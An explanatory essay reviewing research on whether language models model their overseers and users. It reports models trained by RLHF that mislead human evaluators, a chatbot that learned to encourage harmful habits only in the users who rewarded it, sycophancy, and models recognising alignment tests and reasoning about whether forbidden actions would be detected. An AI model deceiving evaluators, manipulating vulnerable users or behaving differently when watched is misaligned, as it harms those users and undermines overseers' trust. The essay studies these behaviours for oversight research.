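Training can adapt a language model to its overseers even if it has no agent model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of the model's answers, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The second model is a policy model of the raters, but it is separate from the language model. The adjustment mostly makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and it doesn't require the language model to represent a rater.

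Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed what this can lead to, using two small models that are now old. In a pilot study, people checking a program usually ran a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. After this training, people given ten minutes per program approved the model's work 14.3 percentage points more often, although it was barely more often correct. On problems that both versions got wrong, people approved 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's.

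The same happened when the models answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, which people had three minutes to check. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

The trained programming model's wrong programs sometimes passed every test that an evaluator wrote, even though training had never included those tests. This could mean that the model represented its evaluators, and Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict the tests people write. But the reward came from a fixed pair of easy tests, with no person involved, and a program shaped to pass some easy tests will tend to pass others. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward were enough to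 produce the effect.

The adaptation can also differ from person to person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. In one version, 98% of the users rewarded the model for sound advice and 2% rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those habits in the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

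The model could do this without judging anyone's character. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or dependent, but the result held even without that implication. Training can apparently attach a behaviour to whatever distinguishes the users who reward it. This requires only a two-row table: encourage if the cue is present, otherwise advise. To show that the model attributes gullibility to people, an experimenter would have to introduce a sign of gullibility that was absent from training and see whether the model treats the user differently. The model's written reasoning discussed the users, mostly justifying the harmful replies as good for them, but Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

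They also point out that, with most paid raters, the system has no information about the individual who will rate it, so training can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share on average. The opposite inference, that a system with no agent model will not adapt to its overseers, is therefore wrong where training has already adapted the system to them. The inference is more reasonable for a particular overseer whom the system meets for the first time.

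### What models represent about their users

Researchers have also looked for representations of users inside language models. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to read a chatbot's internal model of the user and display it during the conversation. The researchers say they don't expect to find a perfectly reliable internal model, and compare their display to an early fuel gauge, which fluctuated but could still show whether there was any fuel.

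A probe's accuracy is not enough by itself to establish a user model, because the words of the conversation may already reveal what the probe detects. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do from the full input. If a probe scores 0.6, the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, the probe has recovered a quarter of what a model could add. Garg applied this check to four well-known probing studies, one of them about the demographics of users, and found that some of their claims hold while the text itself largely explains others.

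Other results call for similar caution. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that a model's activations sorted written profiles of a recommendation system's users into clear groups. These groups reflected the wording of the profiles and matched the genres the users had mostly reviewed no better than chance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the neurons a model used to infer a user's gender from remarks about lifting weights. The prompt forced the model to state a gender, so we can't tell whether it would have made the inference otherwise.

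Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further and edited the representation. After a model had read a conversation, they asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. They then learned to compress its internal state into 128 numbers that, when inserted into a copy that hadn't seen the conversation, made the copy give the same answers. Changing these numbers towards a different kind of user flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit to the uncompressed state and 13% for a random edit.

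They also compared their probes with ones trained on prompts that stated the user's attributes outright. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the comparison probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, so these probes had probably learned to detect the statements.

Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. This is the most relevant result for oversight. Because an intent is a goal and changing it affected the model's behaviour, the result is better evidence of an agent model than any probe, but it isn't conclusive. Holmov and colleagues report that edits to one attribute also flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Requests from people with bad intentions also tend to be dangerous, so the edit may have changed how dangerous the request seemed instead of what the person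 seemed to want. Asking the edited model to rate the request without a user would help distinguish between these explanations.

Assumptions about the user may also contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assumed about people who wanted personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The researchers then trained probes to find directions in the activations of two Llama models that matched these kinds of assumptions. Pushing the activations towards assumptions such as "this user wants emotional support" made the replies more validating, while pushing them towards "this user wants information" made them less so. The effects on factual sycophancy, such as agreeing with a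 wrong answer to a trivia question, were weaker and less consistent.

Cheng and colleagues don't claim that these assumptions are beliefs, and note that the directions may capture only features of language that accompany the assumptions. If the assumptions are a model of the user, they are a poor one, because they fitted conversations between people better than the language models' own conversations with users. People judged that 94% of a set of reassurance-seeking messages called for comfort or validation when addressed to another person, but only 58% when addressed to an AI. A language model could easily have picked up such assumptions from text without learning anything about the user it was talking to.

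All these studies concern who the user is or what the user is looking for. An overseer's verdict also depends on what they have seen of the work and what they expect of the system, and user-attribute probes don't measure either.

### Recognising a test

Models sometimes write about the people or programs that might be checking them. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During one stage of o3's training, the share of samples from these tests in which it wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training itself included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, first reported this in September 2025.

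OpenAI's 2026 post also reports that the model's ability to tell real transcripts from tests when asked afterwards did not significantly improve over the same period. The model may have become more inclined to mention a suspicion it could already have formed. In Firestone's terms, its performance changed, possibly without any change in its competence.

A model can recognise a test without modelling the person who set it, which requires getting that person's aims right. Many tests resemble one another, so recognising one only requires classifying the text. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly conclude that it is in an alignment test meant to see whether it refuses dangerous instructions, and then wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation,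 such as Redwood Research. OpenAI found that its model used "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with safety testing, and more often than it used "OpenAI".

Some of the reasoning comes closer to a model of an overseer. In one environment, o3 was instructed not to use code. It wrote about whether anyone could find out, and concluded that they would because they could see the code it ran. This infers what someone knows from what they can see, as an agent model would. But "they" could be a person or a monitoring program, and written reasoning may not show how a model made its choice. Reasoning about oversight or rewards can also become rare. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model. The falsifying almost stopped too, and OpenAI can't yet say whether the model's reasons changed or it stopped writing them down.

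An experimenter could separate recognising a test from modelling the tester by keeping the test the same and changing who set it. Half of the runs would come from a tester who wants instructions followed exactly, and half from one who wants the model to question bad instructions. The prompt wouldn't state the tester's aim, but it would include the tester's comments on someone else's work, from which the model could infer that aim. A model that only recognises tests would behave the same way for both testers, while one that infers what each tester wants and acts on it would behave differently.
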